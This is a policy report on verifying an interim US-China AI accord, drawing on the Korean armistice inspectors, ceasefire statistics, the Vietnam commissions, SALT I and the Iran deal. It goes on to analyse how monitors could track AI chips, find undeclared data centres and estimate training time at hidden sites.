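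### Nuclear weapons arrive and leave

President Eisenhower settled the matter on 13 June 1957 at the National Security Council, his main forum for foreign and military policy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 326th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that everyone present already accepted that the UNC should announce the suspension, but they disagreed about the 280 mm gun and the Honest John.

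Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called the guns "great monsters", so heavy that engineers had to rebuild roads and bridges to move them. He expected them to cause resentment throughout Asia, and he doubted that North Korea or China would invade while they knew American forces elsewhere could destroy their industry. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that such retaliation would come too late for the 60,000 American troops in Korea, whom an invading army would already have overrun. He wanted the weapons in place behind the front and did not want to report them to the MAC.

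Eisenhower approved the announcement but held back the two weapons while his representatives negotiated with the South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, over cuts to the South Korean army. In August he reserved the decision on timing for himself, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 334th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). On 24 December the US Army received permission to send both weapons (Quarles 1957, *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles)*).

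The first nuclear weapons reached South Korea in January 1958. *A history of U.S. Nuclear Weapons in South Korea* (Kristensen, 2005) lists five systems that arrived that month, including the 280 mm gun, the Honest John and a nuclear landmine. The UNC publicly displayed the guns and rockets at a parade near Seoul on 3 February. The stockpile peaked at about 950 warheads in 1967, then fell to about 540 in 1976 and 150 in 1985. About 100 remained when President George H. W. Bush ordered their withdrawal in 1991.

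On 18 December 1991 the South Korean president, Roh Tae-woo, declared that no nuclear weapons remained in his country. According to Kristensen, Bush said only that he was not about to argue with him. Rumours that some were still there persisted for years. The first known official confirmation of the withdrawal came from an American command history, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Withdrawal of US Nuclear Weapons from Korean Peninsula* (2001). With no inspectors in South Korea to check, North Korea had little more than Roh's statement to rely on.

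### American troops and the fear of another war

Jonsson ranks five reasons why war has not resumed. He puts both sides' desire for peace first and the "balance of fear" second, followed by the two commissions, the armistice text, and South Korea's "sunshine policy" of engagement with the North. The order is his own judgement and he does not test it. The sunshine policy began in 1998, so it cannot explain the first 45 years. The first two reasons overlap, because one of the main explanations he gives for the desire for peace is that both sides know how destructive a war would be.

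All of these explanations predict that war would not resume, so the fact that it did not is no reason to prefer one over another. Periods when one of the supposed causes was missing or changed are more useful for comparing them.

The clearest comparison is between the periods with and without American troops in South Korea. The United States finished withdrawing its troops in June 1949, and the North invaded a year later, as Zala and colleagues recount. Radford told the National Security Council that even a very small American force would probably have prevented the war if it had stayed. After the armistice, the United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea on 1 October 1953 and has kept troops there ever since, and the North has not invaded again. This fits the explanation, though one invasion is thin evidence. The northern side also seems to have regarded the troops as a serious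 obstacle, since it demanded their withdrawal at the MAC six times in 1958 and seven times in 1959.

The alliance restrained the South too. In August 1957 American officials were planning for the possibility that South Korea would restart the war on its own, and Dulles thought it would be very hard to tell which side had begun it. In January 1968 North Korean commandos raided Seoul, trying to reach the Blue House, the president's residence, and in 1983 North Korean agents tried to kill President Chun Doo-hwan with a bomb in Rangoon. Jonsson reports that both times the Americans stopped South Korea from retaliating, which a neutral inspector could not have done.

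Under mutual deterrence, both sides should avoid anything likely to start a full-scale war but may still launch smaller attacks, which fits what happened. The years 1967 to 1969 were so violent that some writers call them the second Korean War. In 1968 North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, and in 1976 its soldiers killed two American officers with axes in a dispute over a tree at Panmunjom. These two crises and the 1993–94 confrontation over North Korea's nuclear programme brought a real risk of war, but each time the two sides drew back and negotiated. After the axe killings the UNC retaliated, the only time it did so in Jonsson's account, and the North did not respond.

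The nuclear weapons in South Korea are a less likely explanation, because the ceasefire held for more than four years before they arrived and has held for more than three decades since they left. Their number peaked in 1967, just as the worst violence since the war was beginning. They may still have helped to deter an invasion while they were there. Kristensen and Norris (2017) note in *A history of US nuclear weapons in South Korea* that American bombers and submarines based elsewhere have protected the country since 1991. But the armistice did not depend on having the warheads in Korea.

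The great powers' wish to avoid another war is hard to separate from deterrence, since they were cautious partly because they feared the damage a war would do. If they wanted to avoid war, we would expect them to restrain their allies and avoid escalation themselves, and the United States did both. China withdrew its remaining troops, roughly 200,000, in 1958, which at least shows that it was not preparing an attack. If Soviet restraint had been essential, the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 should have made war much more likely. A dangerous nuclear crisis did follow within two years, but talks between the United States and North Korea ended it.

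### The line and the demilitarised zone

The demilitarised zone kept the two armies apart, which should have made accidental clashes and surprise attacks less likely, but it was never really demilitarised. The MAC allowed military police into it within days of the armistice, and the soldiers who followed wore police armbands. The North began fortifying its checkpoints there in 1959, and the UNC then fortified its own. In 1958 agents from one side or the other tried to cross the line at least twice a week. The UNC discovered North Korean tunnels beneath the zone in 1974, 1975 and 1978.

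Jonsson finds that both sides respected the position of the Military Demarcation Line even while they broke the rules of the zone around it. But at sea, where the armistice set no border, the two navies fought in disputed waters off the west coast in 1999 and 2002, with more than forty casualties in all, and North Korean artillery shelled a South Korean island in the same area in 2010. A clear line makes accidental clashes less likely, though it does not stop a government that wants to attack.

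### The MAC as a channel

The MAC was poor at judging disputes. By the late 1950s propaganda took up 65 to 70 per cent of the northern senior member's speeches, according to James Lee, the former UNC adviser. Joint teams investigated shootings in the zone about once a month in 1958, usually without result.

The MAC was more useful as a place to talk. In February 1958 North Korean agents hijacked a South Korean airliner with 34 passengers. The northern side said this was not the MAC's business, but 26 of the passengers came home through Panmunjom three weeks later, after the UNC had signed a receipt. The *Pueblo*'s crew returned after the UNC signed a false confession and immediately repudiated it. After the axe killings of 1976 the two sides agreed to divide the Joint Security Area, the part of Panmunjom where their guards had mixed.

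The armistice survived the collapse of the MAC. In March 1991 the UNC appointed a South Korean general as its senior member for the first time. The North objected that South Korea had not signed the armistice, and it attended no more full meetings. It withdrew its mission in 1994, and China followed that December. Tension rose, but lower-level contacts continued, and from 1998 to 2002 generals from the two sides met under a different name. The governments evidently needed some channel in a crisis, but it did not have to be the MAC.

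### A commission without supervision

By the end of 1959 the NNSC's four delegations had 38 members in total, down from about 770 in 1953. They met every Tuesday for two to four minutes. Once a month they declared that the two sides' reports "had not proved any violation", which meant only that the figures added up. Mueller-Lhotska called the body a "Commission without Supervision", a phrase Jonsson also uses.

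The commission's legal position was also weak. Real wrote that it had lost much of its standing and no longer rested on any understanding shared by the two sides. He proposed asking the MAC to define its status and duties. The Poles and Czechoslovaks opposed the idea, the Swedes would not support it, and the question went unanswered.

The commission also turned down some of the few requests it received. When the northern side asked it to inspect the wreck of the F-51 in November 1956, Poland and Czechoslovakia voted to send a team and Sweden and Switzerland voted against. The two pairs had taken the opposite sides over Uiju airfield in 1953. In March 1958 the northern side invited the NNSC to "supervise and inspect" the departure of the Chinese troops. Sweden and Switzerland refused because they regarded the matter as political, although neutral officers could have confirmed a large withdrawal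 with the consent of the side making it. When the northern side complained about the American nuclear weapons, the members needed three meetings to agree on a letter telling the MAC that they had "considered" the complaint.

Even so, both sides wanted the NNSC to remain, and this is the best evidence for its value. Colonel Tore Wigforss, who led the Swedish delegation in 1957, reported that each side saw the commission as a sign that the armistice was still in force. He thought an aggressor would hesitate if neutral officers were present in what would be the first battle zone. His successor, Sven Tilly, wrote that northern officers had told him privately the NNSC was the only obstacle to a new war. UNC officers said roughly the same, but more cautiously. In 1959 even Rhee, whose government had once threatened the inspectors, publicly recognised the Swedish and Swiss work.

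These opinions should be discounted somewhat, because they come from Swedish officers' reports about their own mission, and officers at diplomatic receptions tend to be polite. Both sides also had other reasons to keep the commission. It gave the North a platform for propaganda. The South no longer had to worry that it would obstruct rearmament, and feared that abolishing it would give the North a propaganda victory. Parsons had expressed the American view more coolly in 1956, when he wrote that the NNSC "seems to be doing no harm to us".

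During the Cold War, the commission was the only body with access to the military headquarters in both Kaesong and Seoul, and its members met officers from each side informally. Jonsson credits these contacts with helping to calm the crises of 1968 and 1976, as well as a 1984 gun battle at Panmunjom that began when a Soviet citizen ran across the line to defect. After the 1976 and 1984 incidents, the commission also helped introduce safety measures. Its usefulness as a go-between is more plausible than the idea that its presence held back an army, since its officers were at Panmunjom throughout the violence of the late 1960s and did not prevent it.

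### The northern expulsions

North Korea cut back that presence in the 1990s, which tested how much it mattered. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, North Korea refused to accept the Czech Republic as its successor on the commission, although the UNC did, and the delegation left on 3 April. Poland was by then no longer a communist ally, and the North forced its delegation out in early 1995. That May it also barred the Swedes and Swiss from entering the northern half of Panmunjom without special permission. According to Jonsson, North Korea wanted direct talks with American officers and eventually a peace treaty with the United States alone.

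The remaining commission was neutral in name but worked only on the southern side of the line. Poland kept its seat, and its representative regularly travelled through South Korea to Panmunjom to sign documents. Sweden and Switzerland stayed permanently. Their officers helped with the salvage operation after the naval battle of 2002, interviewed North Korean defectors and attended the return of soldiers' remains. In 2005 the NNSC took on broader duties, joining UNC helicopter inspections of the demilitarised zone and observing US and South Korean military exercises. Observers can confirm that an exercise is not cover for an attack, but the North had no dealings with them and little reason to rely on their findings.

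Sweden and Switzerland were still at Panmunjom in September 2023, when Zala and colleagues described the commission's mere presence as a guarantor of the armistice. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the ceasefire continued after 1995, since by then North Korea had removed half of the commission and cut off the other half.

### The promise that survived

The commanders made two promises in 1953, and only the promise not to fight survived, though in a limited form. Jonsson calls the result "negative peace", a term from the peace researcher Johan Galtung, meaning that direct violence is absent or reduced but the conflict behind it is not settled. On 27 May 2009 North Korea declared that the armistice no longer bound it. The UNC replied the next day that the armistice was still binding, and neither side went to war over the disagreement.

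The promise not to build up arms failed. Foreign troop numbers stayed below their 1953 level because the United States wanted to save money and China withdrew its troops, but both sides brought in new weapons and North Korea eventually built nuclear ones. The neutral inspectors had come to Korea to check this promise, and the reference case for an AI accord resembles it. The ceasefire outlasted the promise mainly because of American troops, the fear of a ruinous war and a line that both armies could see.

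## How have other truces and interim arms accords fared under outside monitors?

The Korean ceasefire survived for several reasons, so it alone cannot show whether outside monitors usually help. Political scientists have compared ceasefires between states statistically, but interim arms accords are too rare for that and have to be examined one at a time.

### Forty-eight ceasefires

The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna (2004), in *Interstate Peacekeeping*, studied the ceasefires in wars between states that ended from 1946 to 1997. Each of her 48 cases is a ceasefire between two of the main belligerents, so one war can supply several cases if it had several main belligerents or stopped more than once. She counts a ceasefire as having failed only if the same two states later fought another full-scale war, which happened in 21 cases. The 1978 ceasefire between Ethiopia and Somalia therefore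 counts as a success, even though fighting between them killed about 300 people in 1987.

War resumed in 18 of the 34 cases (53 per cent) where outside personnel, either unarmed monitors or lightly armed peacekeepers, were present, but in only 3 of the 14 cases (21 per cent) where they were absent. Fortna compares this to the presence of more police in neighbourhoods with more crime. Governments rarely send monitors after one side has won outright, when the beaten country is in no position to fight again soon.

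She used hazard analysis to make a fairer comparison. The hazard is the risk that war breaks out in a given period if peace has lasted until then. The method estimates how that risk changes with each circumstance, such as how decisively the war ended, how often the two states had clashed before it, and how evenly they were matched, while holding the others constant. It can also include ceasefires still in force when the data end, so Korea counts as a peace that had lasted at least until January 1998, with no assumption about what came later.

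On this comparison, unarmed monitors cut the risk of another war by 85 per cent and armed peacekeepers by 90 per cent. The size of the mission made no measurable difference. For example, if an unmonitored ceasefire had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Cutting the annual risk by 85 per cent, to 1.5 per cent, would raise that chance to about 86 per cent.

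Other parts of an agreement seem to affect how long peace lasts. Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) identifies demilitarised zones, joint commissions for settling disputes and explicit guarantees from outside powers. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) reviews her results on each. Peace almost always lasted where a zone kept the armies at least two kilometres apart, and it broke down in every case where the zone was limited or partial. Joint commissions of the former enemies were associated with longer peace, while continuing mediation by a third party was associated with a higher risk of war. The evidence for guarantees is thin because they are so rare, though the American defence treaty with South Korea is one example.

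### How Korea enters the figures

The Korean armistice accounts for four of the 48 cases, because Fortna pairs the United States and South Korea each with China and North Korea. She lists all four as ceasefires with unarmed monitors (the NNSC), and the peace lasted in all four. War resumed in 18 of the other 30 monitored cases, or 60 per cent. Because the four are not independent, Fortna groups ceasefires from the same conflict when she calculates how certain her estimates are.

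Fortna codes the NNSC generously. She marks the UN observers in the Middle East and Kashmir as inactive in the years when they did little, but not the NNSC, though its inspections stopped in 1956. Because the commission kept an office at Panmunjom, she counts Korea as monitored for more than forty years. She does not rely much on the case, however. In a note, she says the monitors may have helped to some extent but calls the outcome "overdetermined" by nuclear deterrence, meaning that deterrence could have kept the peace without them.

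Korea also had almost everything on Fortna's list of useful measures: a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide, a joint commission, monitors and an American guarantee. When such measures are adopted together, their separate effects are hard to estimate, even with a good statistical method. Fortna reran her analysis with demilitarised zones and arms-control measures included. The estimated effect of peacekeeping stayed the same but became less certain, and in some versions it was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

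### Did strong agreements go to easy cases?

Sceptics argue that agreements merely reflect what the parties already intend. Governments that want peace accept monitors and buffer zones that governments planning another attack would refuse, so the strong agreements would have lasted anyway. If they are right, the 85 per cent figure reflects the parties' good intentions rather than the effect of the agreements.

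Fortna answered by looking at where monitors and peacekeepers went. They were much more likely to go where the war had ended in a draw, the outcome after which war most often resumes. Armed forces were more likely where the two states had a long history of clashes. However, new missions were less likely after wars that had threatened one side's existence. On balance the missions went to the harder cases, so an analysis that missed some of that difficulty would understate their effect. In *Peace Time* (2018, first published in 2004), she finds the same pattern in agreements generally, with states usually investing more in them when peace is hardest to keep.

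This answers the objection well for factors that a researcher can measure, such as battle deaths and past disputes, but intentions are harder to account for. Exhaustion after a drawn war, for example, could explain both why two enemies accepted monitors and why they did not fight again. The usual remedy is to find something that affects whether monitors are sent but does not otherwise affect peace. Fortna could not find one, and she describes her own method as a somewhat clumsier substitute.

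Charap and colleagues summarise other studies that reached different results. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen used Fortna's data and found that a well-designed agreement will not restrain a government that expects to win better terms by fighting. Nigel Lo, Barry Hashimoto and Dan Reiter extended the list to 188 ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found that the overall strength of an agreement had no effect on how long peace lasted. But on-site verification and aerial surveillance did have an effect, so their study is evidence against strong agreements as a package more than against monitoring.

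Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires imposed by third parties were more likely to fail. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, compared similar ceasefires with and without each kind of outside pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure made no long-term difference, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Korea fits this pattern, since American troops stayed after the signing.

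For an AI accord, the main limitation of all this research is that it measures whether war resumed, not whether the parties kept promises to limit weapons. Korea therefore counts as a success even though paragraph 13(d) lasted only four years.

### What the monitors did

Fortna notes that governments mostly rely on their own intelligence to detect an attack. In her account, monitors help by settling small incidents before they spread and by judging who started a clash. She also treats their presence as a signal of a government's intentions, since one that plans to attack will be reluctant to admit them, and expelling them reveals something about its plans.

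The border between El Salvador and Honduras gives the clearest evidence on small incidents. After the two countries' war in 1969, the Organization of American States sent 33 observers and withdrew all but two within six months. Clashes broke out, the observers returned and the clashes subsided. The organisation ended the mission by December 1971, although both governments asked it to continue. Serious fighting followed in 1976, and the observers went back again. The timing suggests that they helped, but a clash at its height will often subside whether or not observers arrive.

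Expelling monitors can serve as a warning, as it did in Egypt in 1967. A UN force had patrolled Egypt's border with Israel for ten years when President Nasser told it to leave. It had to go because it operated with his consent. Israel took the expulsion as a sign that an attack was coming and struck first. Expelling inspectors from an AI facility would be just as visible, even if they had found nothing there.

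Monitors have done worst at assigning blame. In 1965 UN observers in Kashmir reported that Pakistan was sending guerrillas across the ceasefire line. Secretary-General U Thant showed both governments a draft public statement. When Pakistan objected, he decided to say nothing, because he thought ending the fighting mattered more than naming who started it. India concluded that it could not rely on the UN and has not fully cooperated with the observers since.

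The same weakness appeared in eastern Ukraine after the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015. Charap and colleagues report that the monitoring mission had grown to 689 people by February 2022 and recorded ceasefire violations almost every day, but had no mandate to say who was responsible. Russia had withdrawn its officers from the joint military centre in December 2017. The second agreement greatly reduced the fighting but never stopped it, and ended with Russia's full-scale invasion.

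### Two commissions in Vietnam

The monitors most like the NNSC worked in Vietnam. In July 1954 France and the communist-led Viet Minh, which had fought it for independence, signed an agreement at Geneva that divided the country near the 17th parallel. Articles 16 and 17 followed the Korean rules on replacing troops and weapons, with seven listed points of entry in each half of the country.

The negotiators did change the membership of the inspectorate. The International Commission for Supervision and Control had three members: Canada from the Western side, Poland from the communist side, and neutral India in the chair. It could settle most questions by majority vote, so India could break the sort of tie that had paralysed the NNSC over Uiju airfield, but decisions on the gravest kinds of violation required unanimity.

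In June 1962 the commission used that power. India and Canada found that North Vietnam had sent men and arms to support attacks in the South, and Poland dissented. The commission also found that South Vietnam had broken the limits by accepting much more American military aid. The number of American military personnel in the country rose from under a thousand in 1960 to roughly 11,000 by the end of 1962. Both findings were clear and largely right, but neither North Vietnam nor the United States changed course. The casting vote allowed the commission to reach findings but did not settle how to act on them.

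The 1954 agreement was also tied to a political settlement that never came. The Geneva powers had called for elections across Vietnam in July 1956. South Vietnam had not signed the agreement and refused to hold them, and the United States supported its refusal. By then the French army, one of the two that had signed the ceasefire, had left and could no longer uphold it. The commission stayed until 1973, through most of a much larger war.

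The Paris agreement of 27 January 1973 required American troops to leave South Vietnam within 60 days. It allowed North Vietnamese troops already in the South to remain, and under Article 7 the forces in the South could replace weapons only piece for piece, as in Korea. For its new inspectorate, the International Commission of Control and Supervision, the agreement returned to the Korean formula of two members from each camp, with Canada and Indonesia on one side and Hungary and Poland on the other. The commission had up to 1,160 people, far more than the NNSC, but could issue a report only if all four members agreed.

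Fighting continued from the first days. In April 1973 a helicopter carrying commission members was shot down, killing all nine people on board. Canada concluded that it was helping to maintain a pretence and left at the end of July, and Iran took its place. In August the US Congress barred further American military action in Indochina, which removed the main threat that might have deterred North Vietnam. Its army took Saigon on 30 April 1975, 27 months after the agreement.

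The failure of the 1973 monitors in Vietnam hardly shows in the statistics. Fortna writes that events quickly overtook the monitors, but she lists the ceasefire as one between North Vietnam and the United States. Those two countries never fought again, so the case counts as a monitored ceasefire that lasted. She dates the ceasefire between North and South Vietnam to the fall of Saigon, when South Vietnam ceased to exist.

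### SALT I, an arms limit with no inspectors

The Interim Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972 had no outside monitors. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and was meant to last five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller treaty.

The agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither side could start building more fixed launchers on land after 1 July 1972, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. A protocol capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and a side could approach its cap only by retiring older launchers. The United States accepted the unequal totals partly because it was ahead elsewhere, such as in bombers and missiles with several warheads.

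Each side checked the other with national technical means, chiefly photographic satellites. Article V prohibited both interference with these and deliberate concealment that would impede verification. The negotiators had chosen to limit missile silos and missile submarines, which satellites could count. A silo takes many months to build and cannot be moved, and a submarine has to be assembled in a shipyard.

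The two governments took complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private. In 1976 the Soviet Union acknowledged there that it was late in dismantling old launchers it had replaced with new ones on submarines. It agreed to catch up, and to send no more submarines with new launchers on sea trials until it had. Like the MAC, the commission had equal delegations and no tie-breaking vote. It worked better because both governments brought good pictures of their own and neither was trying to win over an audience.

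The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977 without a successor. Shortly before, the United States and the Soviet Union each announced that it would keep to the limits while talks continued, as long as the other did. They signed SALT II in June 1979, but President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty never came into force. Both sides still said that they would not undercut either agreement. In May 1986, more than eight years after the Interim Agreement expired, President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations and announced that the United States would no longer be bound by either.

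It is harder to say how much the agreement restrained the two sides. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The number of launchers stayed roughly level, but both sides fitted their missiles with more warheads, and the total they could deliver rose steeply. The limit lasted partly because it left each side free to compete in the way it most wanted to.

### The interim deal with Iran

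The Joint Plan of Action is closest to the reference case because international inspectors checked declared facilities under an agreement that all parties regarded as temporary. Iran reached the agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on 24 November 2013. It took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months, and the parties could renew it by consent.

The deal mainly covered enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors commonly use uranium enriched to below 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5 per cent and to get rid of its stock of nearly 20 per cent material by diluting half and converting the other half into an oxide less suited to further enrichment. It also agreed not to install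 more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to halt major work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium.

In return, the other governments suspended some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen money in instalments over the first six months. Some of the instalments depended on progress with the dilution. Each side therefore gave up a little at a time and could stop if the other did.

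The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checked compliance. Its inspectors already knew the main sites and had an inventory of the declared material. The new deal gave them daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and access to the workshops that made centrifuges. A professional staff under a director general produced the agency's monthly reports, so two member states could not block a finding, as two members of the NNSC could.

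In November 2014, Iran fed uranium gas into a new model of centrifuge, the IR-5, at a research plant. The United States objected that this went beyond the research Iran was allowed to continue, and Iran stopped. The negotiators missed their first two deadlines for a full agreement and extended the interim terms each time. They concluded that agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015. The interim limits stayed in force until that agreement took effect on 16 January 2016.

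The interim deal had thus held for almost two years and done what it was meant to do. President Trump withdrew the United States from the fuller deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran began to exceed them the following year. Reliable monitoring was not enough to keep the United States in the deal once a new American government objected to its terms.

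### What the lasting accords had in common

| Accord | What it limited | Who checked | How long it held | What ended it | Final settlement in sight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1954 | Foreign troops, new weapons, bases | India, Canada, Poland | Openly broken by 1962 | Rearmament and a new war | Elections planned for 1956, never held |
| Vietnam, 1973 | Foreign troops, new weapons | Canada (later Iran), Indonesia, Hungary, Poland | Broken from the start | Northern victory in 1975 | Political talks that led nowhere |
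| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Each side's own satellites | Five years, then informally until 1986 | American decision | Yes; SALT II signed but not ratified |
| Iran, 2013 | Enrichment, centrifuges, Arak reactor | IAEA | Almost two years | Replacement by the fuller deal | Yes; reached in 2015 |

SALT I and the Iranian deal limited things that monitors had a realistic chance of counting. Silos stood in the open, and the IAEA had measured Iran's declared uranium before the deal began. In Vietnam, as in Korea, the inspectors watched listed points of entry, but weapons could come in elsewhere. North Vietnam's main supply route, which Americans called the Ho Chi Minh Trail, ran through Laos and bypassed all the inspection posts.

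Both lasting accords also left each party able to retaliate if the other broke the terms. The superpowers could build more launchers, and the governments dealing with Iran could restore sanctions while Iran could resume enrichment. The Korean ceasefire was similar, since both armies remained at the line. In Vietnam, by contrast, first France and then the United States withdrew the forces that had given the other side a reason to comply.

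The third common feature, continuing talks on a fuller agreement, bears on whether an AI accord could do without a final treaty. SALT I and the Iranian deal both outlasted their original deadlines while such talks were under way, and the talks gave each side a reason not to spoil the interim terms. No such talks were under way when the UNC dropped the Korean limit on weapons. SALT also provides some evidence that limits can last without a final treaty, since they survived for years after SALT II had lost any real chance of ratification. However, the two governments did open new talks on strategic arms in 1982.

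These cases are very few and differ in many ways. SALT I had visible launchers, two evenly matched powers, active talks and no outside inspectors, so its survival cannot show which of these mattered most. The cases are also the well-known ones, which may not be typical. They are not a sound basis for estimating the probability that an accord between the United States and China would survive.

SALT I is enough to show that an interim arms limit between rival great powers can last without outside inspectors. The Vietnamese commissions show that inspectors chosen from both camps do not guarantee that such a limit will last, even when a neutral chairman can break a tie. The Iranian deal suggests that outside inspectors can help sustain an interim limit when they start from a known inventory, have daily access and can report without the parties' agreement.

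## How would inspectors count AI chips and check what they are used for?

The inspectors who monitored the interim deal with Iran began with an inventory of declared uranium. No government has a comparable inventory of AI chips, so the monitors of a US-China accord would have to help build one. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that monitoring must cover any stock of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement. Monitors must therefore track new chips from the factory, find existing chips, and check that declared facilities obey the rules.

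Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail first if negotiators lower the compute threshold, because small sites are hard to find. The other two tasks involve chips at sites the monitors already know about.

### Factories as ports of entry

Weapons could reach North Korea without passing through a port of entry, but advanced AI chips come from a few factories that are hard to bypass. Manufacturers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. TSMC also dominates the last difficult step, joining processor and memory in one package.

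Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore count nearly all advanced chips as they were made. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would have monitors follow each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly until its owner installs it in a declared facility. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

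The draft also requires owners to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within one country, and to wait for approval from the agreement's technical body. Inspectors may watch the move. For each group of chips, the register records the location, the type and number of chips, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

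Most of these factories are outside the United States and China. That is an advantage, because neither party could prepare a shipment for inspection as North Korea could at Manpo. But the accord would need the cooperation of governments that had not signed it. Taiwan is the hardest case, since China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent that Taiwan admits IAEA nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States, although it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

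China also has a growing chip industry, which already makes some notable AI chips. Monitors would need access to its plants too, where they would depend on their hosts, as the NNSC did. A secret factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build secretly, and expect this to remain true for some years.

Once chips leave the factory, they could in principle report their own location. A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, to prevent smuggling to China. The options include inspections, statements by the owner, and signals sent by the chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking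 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could track its chips. This is fairly weak evidence, because Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia.

Even if tracking works against smugglers, it is harder to use against a government that controls the chips and the building around them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that location signals could be faked and that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent it. Under an accord, inspectors could use the signals to decide where to go, but they would still have to visit the sites.

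### Finding the chips that already exist

Factory monitoring does not cover the millions of chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips would still matter after newer ones outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Most would come under monitoring through the register that each government submits. The hard part is showing that the register is complete, which means proving that no chips were left out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) lists proving a negative among the challenges of verifying an AI agreement.

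The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch searched permits, company documents and satellite images, but only for very large sites, and located facilities housing about three million chips, or 15 per cent of the total. Governments could do much better, since they can demand sales records, require owners to report, and question the technicians who build data centres.

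Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Many of these chips probably belong to ordinary firms that Epoch had not identified, so the figure is not evidence that a hidden cluster exists.

Satellite images can be used as a separate check on the register. A data centre drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10-megawatt limit is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

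A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. That may well be too low, but inspectors could still visit all of those in the two countries. There are tens of thousands of data centres of about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses each use about that much power.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors are also unlikely to be able to tell AI data centres from other kinds by satellite, although infrared images may show that a building stays at a steady temperature because its machines run constantly. Unlike a picture of a missile silo, a satellite image of a data centre mainly shows inspectors where the building is.

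All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say, monitors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be hard to conceal. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might reveal some of them, and inspectors would then need the right to visit at short notice.

The draft agreement allows "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, but an Executive Council must approve them by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this would let a member government veto an inspection of its own site. The Korean armistice was stronger on paper, because paragraph 28 did not require the accused side's consent.

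### How fast could a hidden site train a model?

An overlooked site matters only if a developer can use it to break the accord before monitors find it. A facility at the satellite limit would have 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume the developer gets 40 per cent of that speed.

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

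10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times larger than the biggest the draft agreement would allow. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more operations than this. The same calculation for other sites gives the following times.

| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Would monitors find it? |
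|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 8 years | Often not |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 290 days | Mostly, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days | Very likely |

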